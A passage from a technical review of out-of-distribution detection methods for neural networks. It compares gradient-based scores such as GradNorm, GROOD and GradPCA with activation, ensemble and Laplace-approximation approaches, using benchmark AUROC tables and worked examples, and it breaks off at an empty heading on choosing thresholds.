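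The 2023 paper does the same thing with five-fold cross-validation. It trains on four fifths of the gradients from both kinds of image, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been tested. The results therefore resemble those of the oracle test for activations. They show that gradient norms contain information about these particular OOD collections, but not that a detector could use that information to flag something new.

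Some of the rival methods also benefited from tuning. For example, Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of the Mahalanobis method for each type of attack. But the highest softmax probability uses no OOD examples. The results below are AUROCs for a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gradient norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
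| LSUN (scenes), resized | 0.921 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet, resized | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.858 |

On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD dataset, the gradient detector did worse than the softmax probability even though it had been trained on CIFAR-100 gradients. This counts against the idea that gradient norms are especially good at revealing missing features. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images also looked different from the familiar ones. Training the same detector on activation norms from the same layers would be a fairer test of gradients, but the published results don't include that comparison.

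In one experiment in the 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues trained the detector on one type of adversarial attack and tested it on others. It still reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on attacks that add slight, carefully chosen changes to an image. On the "semantic" attack, which turns a photograph into a negative, AUROC fell from 0.90 to about 0.61 with a ResNet. The detector had learned to recognize the gradients of one family of attacks, which helped little with a different kind of anomaly.

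### A detector that never saw the unknown classes

Lee and AlRegib (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gradient-Based Representations*, had already tried a stricter design. They treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and held out the other four for testing. To train the detector without the held-out classes, they trained a classifier on four of the known classes, treated the other two as unknown, and taught the detector to separate the two groups by their gradients. They then applied the detector to a new classifier trained on all six known classes.

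The detector's AUROC was 0.838, well above the 0.677 for the highest softmax probability but below two newer methods that don't use gradients, at 0.895 and 0.903. Lee and AlRegib attribute the shortfall to the small number of classes available for training the detector, since the gradient sizes of known and unknown classes overlapped more in that setting. The result shows that gradient norms can help detect classes the detector was not trained on, but not that they contain more than activations do.

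The method did better when it had to label CIFAR-10 images correctly and reject unknown images from other datasets, ImageNet and LSUN. It scored between 0.842 and 0.922 on four collections, compared with 0.806 to 0.840 for the method that had scored best on the held-out classes. But the researchers had raised the detector's threshold to 0.95 after seeing which values worked best with the unknown CIFAR-10 classes, so the detector had some help from unknown examples.

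More recent work supports the general claim that a network's loss is more sensitive to its parameters on unfamiliar inputs. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the highest curvature was 6.1 times as large on near-OOD images as on familiar ones, and 16.9 times as large on far-OOD images.

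Computing this curvature for every new image would be too slow, so the detector measures curvature with respect to the last layer's activations instead of the parameters. It can't recover information that earlier layers discarded, but it still improved average AUROC by 1.63% over previous methods. On standard benchmarks, a detector can therefore use this sensitivity without computing parameter gradients.

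## Do gradient scores work because of the gradient?

Lee and colleagues' detector was a separate network trained on the same kinds of unfamiliar images it was tested on. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a gradient score that needs neither a second network nor unfamiliar examples. On ImageNet, it clearly beat established detectors that used activations or outputs. But GradNorm can be computed from two numbers that the forward pass already provides, so its success is weak evidence that gradients contain additional information.

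### How GradNorm works

The network computes softmax probabilities for the image as usual. GradNorm compares them with an artificial target that gives every class the same probability (1/3 each for three classes). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from this target. It differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so both have the same gradient.

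GradNorm computes the gradient for only the last layer's weights. It adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries (the L1 norm) and treats a small total as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on an ImageNet classifier with four collections of OOD photographs: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures. They compared it with other scores, including the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to the power of each logit. A high energy score means the input looks familiar. For the logits 2 and 0 in the cat-and-dog network, the sum is 8.39 and the energy score is 2.13.

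| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 0.863 |
| Energy | 71.03% | 0.827 |
| Highest softmax probability | 76.96% | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.69% | 0.620 |

GradNorm also beat the energy score with a second ImageNet classifier of a different design, with an FPR95 of 41.00% against 51.29%.

### Why familiar images have larger gradients here

Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images, because the network would have to learn new features to represent them. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients for familiar images. A network is usually confident about a familiar image, so its prediction is far from uniform and would have to change a lot to become uniform.

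Both expectations can be right, because the size of the gradient depends on the target. In the last layer, the error signal for each class is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Suppose a three-class network assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to a familiar image, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to an unfamiliar one. The table shows the sum of the absolute error signals for two possible targets.

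| Target | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| The predicted class | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues found the same reversal on real images. When they used the predicted class as the target, gradients were smaller for familiar images than for OOD images, as expected after training to minimise this loss. But their sizes overlapped heavily, and on one of the scene datasets FPR95 was 48.35 percentage points higher than with the uniform target.

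Lee and AlRegib's confounding label sets a separate target of 1 for every class, so its error signals depend on how high each logit is, not on how evenly the softmax function divides the probability. Their detector also learns from examples whether a large gradient means "familiar" or "unfamiliar". When Huang and colleagues trained that detector on random noise instead of real OOD images, its FPR95 was 15.45 points worse than GradNorm's.

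The meaning of a large gradient therefore depends on the target. With a uniform target, the familiar image requires the larger change, even though the network already has the features to represent it.

### The same score without a backward pass

The gradient entry for a last-layer weight is the error signal for its class times the activation entering it, as in any fully connected layer. Let hᵢ be the activations entering the last layer, pⱼ the predicted probabilities and C the number of classes. The entry for the weight from activation i to class j is hᵢ(pⱼ − 1/C). GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these entries, and the sum splits into two factors:

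S = Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢ| × |pⱼ − 1/C| = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|)

The sum over i is the L1 norm of the activations, which papers often call the feature norm. The sum over j measures how far the prediction is from uniform.

Suppose the activation norm in the example is 10 for the familiar image and 6 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar image's score is 10 × (0.467 + 0.233 + 0.233) = 9.33, and the unfamiliar image's score is 6 × (0.167 + 0.033 + 0.133) = 2.0. Both factors are larger for the familiar image, so multiplying them widens the gap.

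With the predicted class as the target, the scores would be 10 × 0.4 = 4 and 6 × 1 = 6. The activation norm is larger where the error signal is smaller, so multiplying the two narrows the relative gap between the two groups. This may be one reason they overlapped so much in that test.

A forward pass is enough to compute both factors. If a last layer has 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes, its weight gradient has more than two million entries, but 3,048 numbers from the forward pass determine all of them.

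Adding up the entries also discards most of the information in them. The activations (4, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 10) both add up to 10, so GradNorm can't tell them apart if the predictions are equally far from uniform. It therefore can't detect that the pattern itself is unfamiliar. It mostly detects weak activations and unconfident predictions, which fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

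Huang and colleagues derived this factorisation themselves and tested each factor alone. The activation norm had an average FPR95 of 71.00% and the distance from uniform 73.18%, compared with 54.70% for the product. They conclude that GradNorm works well because it captures joint information from the activations and the output. That is a good reason to combine the two factors, but combining them doesn't require computing a gradient.

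The factorisation also changes how to interpret some of their other results. GradNorm did better than the KL divergence used directly as a score. They present this as evidence for the gradient, but the divergence depends only on the output, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of adding the activation norm. They also found that the L1 norm worked much better than the L2 (Euclidean) norm, which Lee and AlRegib had used. The L2 norm of this gradient splits into two factors in the same way, so choosing a norm amounts to choosing how to summarise the activations and the output.

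### Where GradNorm fails

GradNorm multiplies by the activation norm, so it depends on familiar images having larger norms, which isn't the case in every network. PostMax, one of the detectors in the COSTARR experiments, instead divides the largest logit by the norm.

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports GradNorm's results on later benchmarks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.549 on near-OOD images and 0.576 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.880 and 0.907 for the highest softmax probability. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GradNorm did worse than the softmax probability on near-OOD images (0.730 against 0.760) but better on far-OOD images (0.903 against 0.852).

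With two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, GradNorm's AUROC was between 0.355 and 0.476, so it ranked pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order more often than not. A reversed activation norm is a likely cause, though these results don't separate the effects of GradNorm's two factors.

GradNorm did worse as the network grew, even with the type of network it was first tested on. Huang and colleagues found that making a 101-layer network three times as wide raised GradNorm's FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%.

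### Removing the gradient

If GradNorm works because of its two factors, other combinations of activations and outputs should work as well. Igoe, Chung and colleagues tested this in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022).

The first experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, each tested with images from the other two datasets as OOD inputs. Over the six pairs, the distance from uniform alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.932 for the highest softmax probability and 0.906 for GradNorm. Other gradient scores, with different targets and norms, were tested on the last layer and on the whole network. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.725 to 0.926, all below that of the distance from uniform.

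The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images were house numbers, GradNorm scored 0.995 and the distance from uniform scored 0.948. When the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs, GradNorm scored 0.896 and the distance from uniform scored 0.974. The two scores differ only in the activation norm, so it helped on some pairs and hurt on others.

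On ImageNet, the activation norm was more consistently useful. The table gives average AUROC on the four OOD collections that Huang and colleagues used.

| Output measure | Alone | Multiplied by the activation norm |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |

The activation norm times the energy score beat GradNorm on all four collections, although Igoe and colleagues built it by swapping one factor for another, without computing a gradient. A different activation norm raised the average to 0.917. They admit this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose the norm using the test data.

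They also found that a natural choice of gradient score can perform badly. ExGrad computes a gradient for each possible label and averages the norms, weighting each by the probability the network gives that label. It was the best gradient score on the small datasets, but it averaged only 0.694 on ImageNet. ExGrad also factors into an activation norm and an output term, but its output term is larger when the network is less confident. The two factors therefore push the score in opposite directions, as they do for GradNorm with the predicted class as the target.

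### Do earlier layers reveal missing features?

If unfamiliar images have distinctive gradients because the network needs new features, the gradients of the earlier layers, which compute the features, should be especially useful. Huang and colleagues compared GradNorm scores computed from different parts of their ImageNet classifier, which has four large blocks of layers before the last layer.

| Parameters used | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
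|---|---|---|
| First block | 73.52% | 0.764 |
| Second block | 74.34% | 0.766 |
| Third block | 71.73% | 0.781 |
| Fourth block | 65.07% | 0.851 |
| All parameters | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| Last layer | 54.70% | 0.863 |

The score worked best with gradients from the last layer alone, and including the rest of the network made it worse. This is evidence against the missing-features explanation, at least for gradient size. It doesn't show that gradients from earlier layers lack useful information, because GradNorm adds millions of entries together, and a few informative ones would have little effect on the total.

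Igoe and colleagues designed BatchGrad to test the missing-features explanation more directly. They point out that the usual gradient concerns only the output for one image. A network could change that output without learning anything that applies to other images, so the gradient needn't reflect missing features. BatchGrad therefore adds one training image from each class to the loss, so that reducing the loss also means classifying familiar images correctly. If gradients reflected a need for new features, they argue, the whole network's gradient should work better than the last layer's. But on the six small pairs, the whole-network version averaged an AUROC of 0.787 and the last-layer version 0.925.

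This test is weaker than it looks. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, BatchGrad adds the training images' gradients to the test image's gradient and then takes the norm, which doesn't measure how much the network would have to change to fit all the images at once. ExGrad, the same score without the added images, had almost identical averages for the whole network (0.926) and the last layer (0.925), so the drop to 0.787 must come from adding the training images, not from using the whole network.

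The simpler comparisons are better evidence. Using the whole network made almost no difference for ExGrad and lowered GradNorm's average on the small datasets from 0.906 to 0.892.

Together, these experiments refute the claim that GradNorm's results depend on information found only in gradients. They also make it unlikely that a gradient's total size is a good measure of missing features. A detector might still get more information from a gradient's direction, which all of these scores discard. In the two-input unit, only the gradient's direction distinguished the unfamiliar input (2, 3) from some familiar ones.

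### GROOD: a gradient for an artificial point

GROOD, a method by ElAraby and colleagues, uses both the size and the direction of a gradient, but not a gradient with respect to the network's parameters. It takes the activations just before the last layer, averages them for each class to get a class prototype, and adds one artificial prototype to represent OOD inputs.

The method makes the OOD prototype without real OOD images. It mixes the early-layer activations of training images with the average activations for the second most likely class. The rest of the network then processes the mixtures, and the OOD prototype is the average of the resulting activations.

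GROOD classifies an input by its distance to each prototype, using minus the distance as the logit. It then computes how the loss for a familiar class would change if the OOD prototype moved. The gradient has a simple formula:

gradient = p_ood × (h − q) / ‖h − q‖

Here h is the input's activations, q is the OOD prototype and p_ood is the probability that the input belongs to that prototype. The fraction is a unit vector pointing from q towards h. The score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest training-image gradient.

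For example, suppose the only class prototype is at (0, 0) and the OOD prototype is at (4, 0). A familiar input at (0, 0) has a p_ood of 0.018 and a gradient of (−0.018, 0). An input at (0, 3) is 3 from the class prototype and 5 from the OOD prototype, so its p_ood is 0.119 and its gradient is about (−0.095, 0.072). If the familiar input is the only training example, the second input's score is the distance between the two gradients, about 0.105.

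The formula uses only the activations and the prototypes, so GROOD can't recover anything that the network discarded before this layer. The gradient describes the same activations in a different form, which might still make unfamiliar inputs easier to separate from familiar ones.

ElAraby and colleagues compared gradients with distances on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD images, the AUROC was 0.799 for the distance to an artificial prototype, 0.894 for the gradient's L1 norm and 0.912 for the full method. They conclude that gradients capture more than raw distances do. But the distance to one artificial prototype ignores the class prototypes, so it is a poor measure of how well activations can detect OOD images. A better comparison is KNN, which scores an image by the distance from its activations to those of nearby training images.

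| Classifier | GROOD, near-OOD | KNN, near-OOD | GROOD, far-OOD | KNN, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.789 | 0.802 | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.789 | 0.711 | 0.948 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.906 |

GROOD is usually better, but the margin is very small except on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. There, NCI, another activation-based method, came close to GROOD on near-OOD images (0.786) and did better on far-OOD images (0.955). NCI compares an input's activations with the last-layer weights for the predicted class.

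The choice of OOD prototype had a larger effect than some of these differences. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, the average of the class prototypes gave an AUROC of 0.713, the artificial mixtures 0.789, and a prototype made from corrupted photographs 0.835. Using 100 images from the same OOD collection as the test images raised it to 0.910. As with the Mahalanobis distance, much of the remaining error came from not knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images would be like.

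### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients with respect to the network's parameters and gives a theoretical reason why their direction should help. The reason depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much learning from one input would change the network's output for another. For two inputs, the NTK is the inner product of their gradients, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Computing these gradients requires no target label because they are gradients of the network's output, not of a loss.

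In the two-input unit, the gradient of the output is the input itself. The kernel for (1, 0) and (2, 0) is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. If a training step adds 0.1 times the gradient for (1, 0) to the weights, the output for (2, 0) rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The kernel for (1, 0) and (0, 3) is 0, so the same step doesn't affect the output for (0, 3).

In a well-trained classifier, the kernel tends to be large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes, a pattern researchers call NTK alignment. Gradients for familiar images therefore lie close to a small set of directions, roughly one per class, even if the network has millions of parameters. An image whose gradient points elsewhere is probably unfamiliar.

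GradPCA finds these directions by computing the average gradient for each class, subtracting the overall average and applying PCA. For a new image, it computes the gradient, subtracts the same overall average and measures how much of the result lies along the familiar directions:

score = (length of the part along the familiar directions) / (total length)

In the two-input unit, every familiar gradient lies along (1, 0). If we skip the subtraction, the familiar input (2, 0) scores 1, while (2, 3) scores 2/√13, or about 0.55.

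### When should GradPCA work?

Suppose the gradient changes continuously around an input. Seleznova and colleagues prove that if part of the input's gradient lies outside the space that familiar gradients span, the input is OOD, meaning that it lies outside the region where familiar data can occur at all. An unfamiliar input can still have a gradient entirely inside that space, so a gradient inside it doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

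In practice, researchers have to estimate the familiar directions from a limited sample. The input is still certainly OOD if the square of its score is below this threshold:

1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

Here ε is the largest error in the estimated covariance matrix and λ is the amount of variation along the weakest familiar direction. If λ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.78. If ε is at least a third of λ, the threshold is zero or negative, so the result guarantees nothing. Nobody can calculate ε exactly, because that would require the true covariance matrix.

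The method also can work only if the familiar gradients span fewer dimensions than the gradients of all possible inputs. If the familiar gradients span the whole space, every input scores 1. In the two-input unit, they span fewer dimensions because x₂ is always 0 in training.

These results apply to any continuous list of numbers computed from an input, including activations. Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients are a better choice because alignment is more common than neural collapse, a comparable clustering of activations. They also argue that gradients have so many dimensions that an unfamiliar input is unlikely to match the familiar ones by chance.

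The argument about dimensions doesn't apply to the default version of GradPCA, which uses only the last layer's weights. The gradient of a logit with respect to its own weights is the vector of activations entering the layer, and its gradient with respect to the other classes' weights is zero. If the output is the largest logit, the gradient therefore has the activations in the predicted class's position and zeros elsewhere. If the output is the sum or average of the logits, the gradient is one copy of the activations for each class, up to a constant factor.

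In a simplified case, GradPCA's score with the largest logit is the absolute value of the cosine between the input's activations and the average activations for the predicted class. This case assumes that the network labels every training image correctly, and that GradPCA keeps every class direction and doesn't subtract the overall average. The actual method does subtract the average, so its scores differ, but they still depend only on the activations and the predicted class.

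### Does GradPCA beat methods that use activations?

Seleznova and colleagues compared classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with classifiers trained only on the dataset in question. The table gives average AUROC for GradPCA and three methods that use the activations before the last layer. The PCA method uses reconstruction error, as Fang and colleagues' detectors do.

| Classifier | GradPCA | PCA on activations | KNN | Mahalanobis |
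|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, not pretrained | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 0.821 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.747 |
| ImageNet, not pretrained | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.613 | 0.436 |

GradPCA was the most consistent of the four and had the highest average AUROC of any method tested across the main benchmarks. However, it scored lower than KNN on CIFAR-10, including when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, where GradPCA scored 0.937 and KNN scored 0.960 with the pretrained classifier.

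The ranking also depends on the measure. With the pretrained ImageNet classifier, the kernel PCA method of Fang and colleagues had a worse AUROC than GradPCA (0.788 against 0.821) but a better FPR95 (56.07% against 66.22%).

GradPCA's lead on ImageNet may come partly from using more training images. It used the full training set of more than a million, while KNN used 10,000 (about ten per class) and Mahalanobis distance used 50,000. GradPCA worked equally well with a tenth of the images, but that is still more than either of the other methods used.

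The default GradPCA uses only information already in the activations, so its lead must come from using them better. Comparing gradient directions doesn't by itself guarantee better use of the activations. GradOrth, which also compares gradient directions, reached 0.903 on the ImageNet classifier without pretraining but only 0.661 on the pretrained one.

Gradients from earlier layers can reflect differences that disappear before the final activations. For the CIFAR-10 classifier without pretraining, using gradients from the third of its four blocks raised GradPCA's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.964. For the pretrained classifier, using gradients from the fourth block raised it from 0.960 to 0.980. Gradients from the first two blocks of the classifier without pretraining were almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.442 and 0.544, which Seleznova and colleagues attribute to weak alignment in early layers.

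The best layers were hard to predict. In the pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier, one small group of layers reached 0.972, above the default's 0.940, but the next group reached only 0.830. Seleznova and colleagues recommend choosing layers by testing them, which requires OOD images similar to those the detector will receive in use.

These gains are the best evidence here that parameter gradients can improve on the final activations. But the gains may come from using an earlier layer rather than its gradient, since KNN and the Mahalanobis method used only the activations before the last layer. A direct test would compare GradPCA with those methods applied to activations from the same block.

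## Can estimates of the model's uncertainty fill the gap?

If the training data never constrain a weight, networks with different values for that weight can fit the data equally well and still disagree about an unfamiliar input. That disagreement could reveal a property of the input that one network's activations miss. However, most uncertainty scores measure how unsure a single network is about the label, so they don't capture disagreement between networks.

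### Doubt about the label

A classifier can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard next to a mouse, and softmax has to divide the probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD images. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

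That comparison is deliberately hard because it uses the familiar images most likely to make a model uncertain. But the scores also did badly on ImageNet as a whole. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD collections. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the highest softmax probability and above 60% for the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy. For the largest network, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the softmax score's FPR95 was lower but still between 45% and 56%.

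A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet classifiers were similarly confident about pictures of striped textures.

They found the same problem with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 95.6% on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This is a weaker example because SNLI uses the same task as the training data, so BART's high confidence may have been justified.

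### Separating doubt from disagreement

Researchers often measure uncertainty about the label by entropy, which is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 0.69 if two classes have half each. For several networks, the entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement

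The first part is label uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, which is how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. The table shows three cases for two networks.

| Probabilities of "cat" from the two networks | Total | Label uncertainty | Disagreement |
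|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

An ambiguous familiar photograph might produce the first row, and an unfamiliar one the second. In the second row each network is confident, so neither would give a warning on its own. Mukhoti and colleagues found in practice that the entropy for the same OOD input could be low, high or anything in between, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data they used. An unfamiliar image can also produce the third row, where neither part gives a warning.

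### Deep ensembles

The most common way to measure disagreement is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Researchers train several networks with the same architecture on the same data, but give each one different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They average the networks' predictions to get an answer and use the spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

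The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, but adds that their advantage narrows when researchers first adjust each network's confidence to match how often it is right.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 classifiers with a single classifier and with their own detector, DDU, which uses one network's activations. The table gives AUROC. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in other classes.

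| OOD images | One network, entropy | Five networks, total uncertainty | Five networks, disagreement | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.911 |

The ensemble was clearly better than one network. But using only the disagreement between its networks helped on just one of the three collections, so part of the improvement probably comes from averaging the predictions. DDU did about as well as the ensemble, which suggests that on these benchmarks the ensemble detects little that a suitably trained network's activations don't show.

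Disagreement was more useful in a test on hospital records in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026). Disagreement among five networks trained on intensive-care patients detected newborns as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the highest softmax probability.

### Do the members share the same blind spots?

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal a mistake that all its members make. This can happen with the two-input unit, where x₂ is always 0 in training. Suppose two such units start with w₂ at 0.5 and −0.5, and both learn w₁ = 1. Without weight decay, both output 2 for the familiar input (2, 0), but they output 3.5 and 0.5 for (2, 3). With weight decay, both values of w₂ shrink towards 0, so both units output about 2 for either input. The disagreement disappears even though the training data contained no information about how x₂ affects the correct output.

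*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, makes the same point about ensembles in general. Ensemble disagreement does not directly compare an input with the training inputs, so it detects unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently to them. Researchers have to check by experiment whether the members do so.

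In graph neural networks, which process data such as networks of connected sensors, ensemble members often respond alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their predictions stayed similar under covariate shift, even though their errors grew. Under that shift, using an ensemble instead of one network improved the negative log-likelihood, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process that reported much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the extra uncertainty was justified.

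Image classifiers seem to be less affected. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the members of a deep ensemble for CIFAR-100 disagreed 3.2 times as much on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. But a ratio of averages can exaggerate how well a detector works because it doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. In the hospital test, the measure of disagreement with the highest ratio, 2.72, had a slightly lower AUROC than one with a ratio of 2.32.

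### Recording what the data left open

Bayesian methods can represent a weight as uncertain when the data don't constrain it, even if the best estimate of it is 0. They begin with a range of plausible values for each weight, called the prior, and narrow that range as data arrive.

For the two-input unit, let the prior for each weight have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the noise in the training targets also have a variance of 1. Now add 100 training examples, all at (2, 0). In linear regression, the precision of a weight is 1 divided by its variance. It starts at 1 here, and each example adds the square of the matching input. The precision of w₁ becomes 1 + 100 × 2² = 401, while that of w₂ stays at 1. The variance of the output, leaving out the noise, is therefore:

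variance = x₁²/401 + x₂²/1

This gives about 0.01 for (2, 0) and 9.01 for (2, 3). The best estimate of w₂ is 0, as with weight decay, but the variance shows that only the prior supports that estimate. The ensemble with weight decay lost this information.

The prior also determines how strong the warning is. If the prior variance of w₂ were 0.01 instead of 1, x₂ would add only 0.09 to the variance at (2, 3). A high variance also doesn't always mean an input has a new property. The input (60, 0) has a variance of 8.98, almost the same as (2, 3), because its x₁ is so large.

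### The Laplace approximation

An exact calculation like this is impractical for a deep network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with four steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves upwards when the parameters move away from their trained values. The table of these curvatures is the Hessian, H.
3. Treat the plausible parameters as a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones, with covariance H⁻¹. The distribution is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is nearly flat.
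4. For a new input, compute the gradient g of the output with respect to the parameters. The variance of the output is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g.

In the two-input unit, the curvatures are 401 and 1 and the gradient for the input (2, 3) is also (2, 3), so the formula again gives 4/401 + 9/1 = 9.01. For a deep network, the formula is only an approximation. It also describes only parameters close to the trained ones, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can have parameters that are far apart.

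Under this formula, the model is uncertain about an input if the input's gradient points in directions that the training data did not constrain. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) proves that an estimate of this kind is a Mahalanobis distance between the input's gradient and the training gradients. This distance is large when learning from the input would require an unusual training step.

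The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, so researchers keep only its diagonal, its most important directions, or the part for the last layer.

### Local ensembles

The Laplace formula divides by the curvature, so it breaks down when the curvature is zero, as it is for w₂ if there is no prior. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, use these flat directions as the warning sign. They find the m directions in which the training loss curves most, remove the part of the input's gradient that lies along them, and measure the length of what is left:

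E_m(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ) g(x)‖

The columns of U are the m directions, and I is the identity matrix. With m = 1 in the two-input unit, U is the direction of w₁. The score for (2, 0) is 0, and the score for (2, 3) is the length of (0, 3), which is 3. GradPCA also compares an input's gradient with a set of familiar directions, but it finds those directions from the average gradient of each class instead of the curvature of the loss.

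Madras and colleagues prove that the score is proportional to how much the output varies across a "local ensemble" of slightly different networks that fit the training data about equally well. For example, if w₂ varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the outputs on the training data stay the same, but the output for (2, 3) varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. For deep networks, the result holds approximately for small changes to the weights.

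The score was tested against a real ensemble of 20 networks trained on each of four small datasets. Its correlation with the spread of the networks' predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the ages of shellfish, and 0.50 for diabetes.

Another experiment closely resembles the two-input unit. The experiment added columns to the same datasets, each a weighted average of two existing columns. In some test rows, the added values were replaced with independently drawn ones, so each value looked normal on its own but the relationship no longer held. Local ensembles detected these rows better than the distance to the nearest familiar example did, whether that distance was measured between inputs or between activations. However, the comparison leaves out the Mahalanobis distance between raw inputs, which should easily detect a broken linear relationship.

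### A harder test with faces

Madras and colleagues then used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "male" and "eyeglasses". In one training set, every man wore glasses and no woman did. The classifier had to predict "male" and could do so from the glasses alone. It was wrong on 98% of faces that broke this pattern, which were men without glasses and women with them. The detector had to flag these faces.

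They tried two versions of the score, one using the gradient of the output and the other using the gradient of the loss. For the loss version, they computed a score for each possible label and took the lowest. The table gives AUROC for four pairs of label and misleading attribute.

| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
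| Nearest neighbour, all activations | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, output gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

The loss version did best on the first two pairs, but its results closely follow those of the softmax probability. The loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by an error signal, and the lowest error signal over the possible labels is small when the network is confident. So most of its success there probably comes from the network's confidence, as part of GradNorm's did. The output version, which the theory about varying predictions describes directly, never scored above 0.582.

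### Choosing the cut-off

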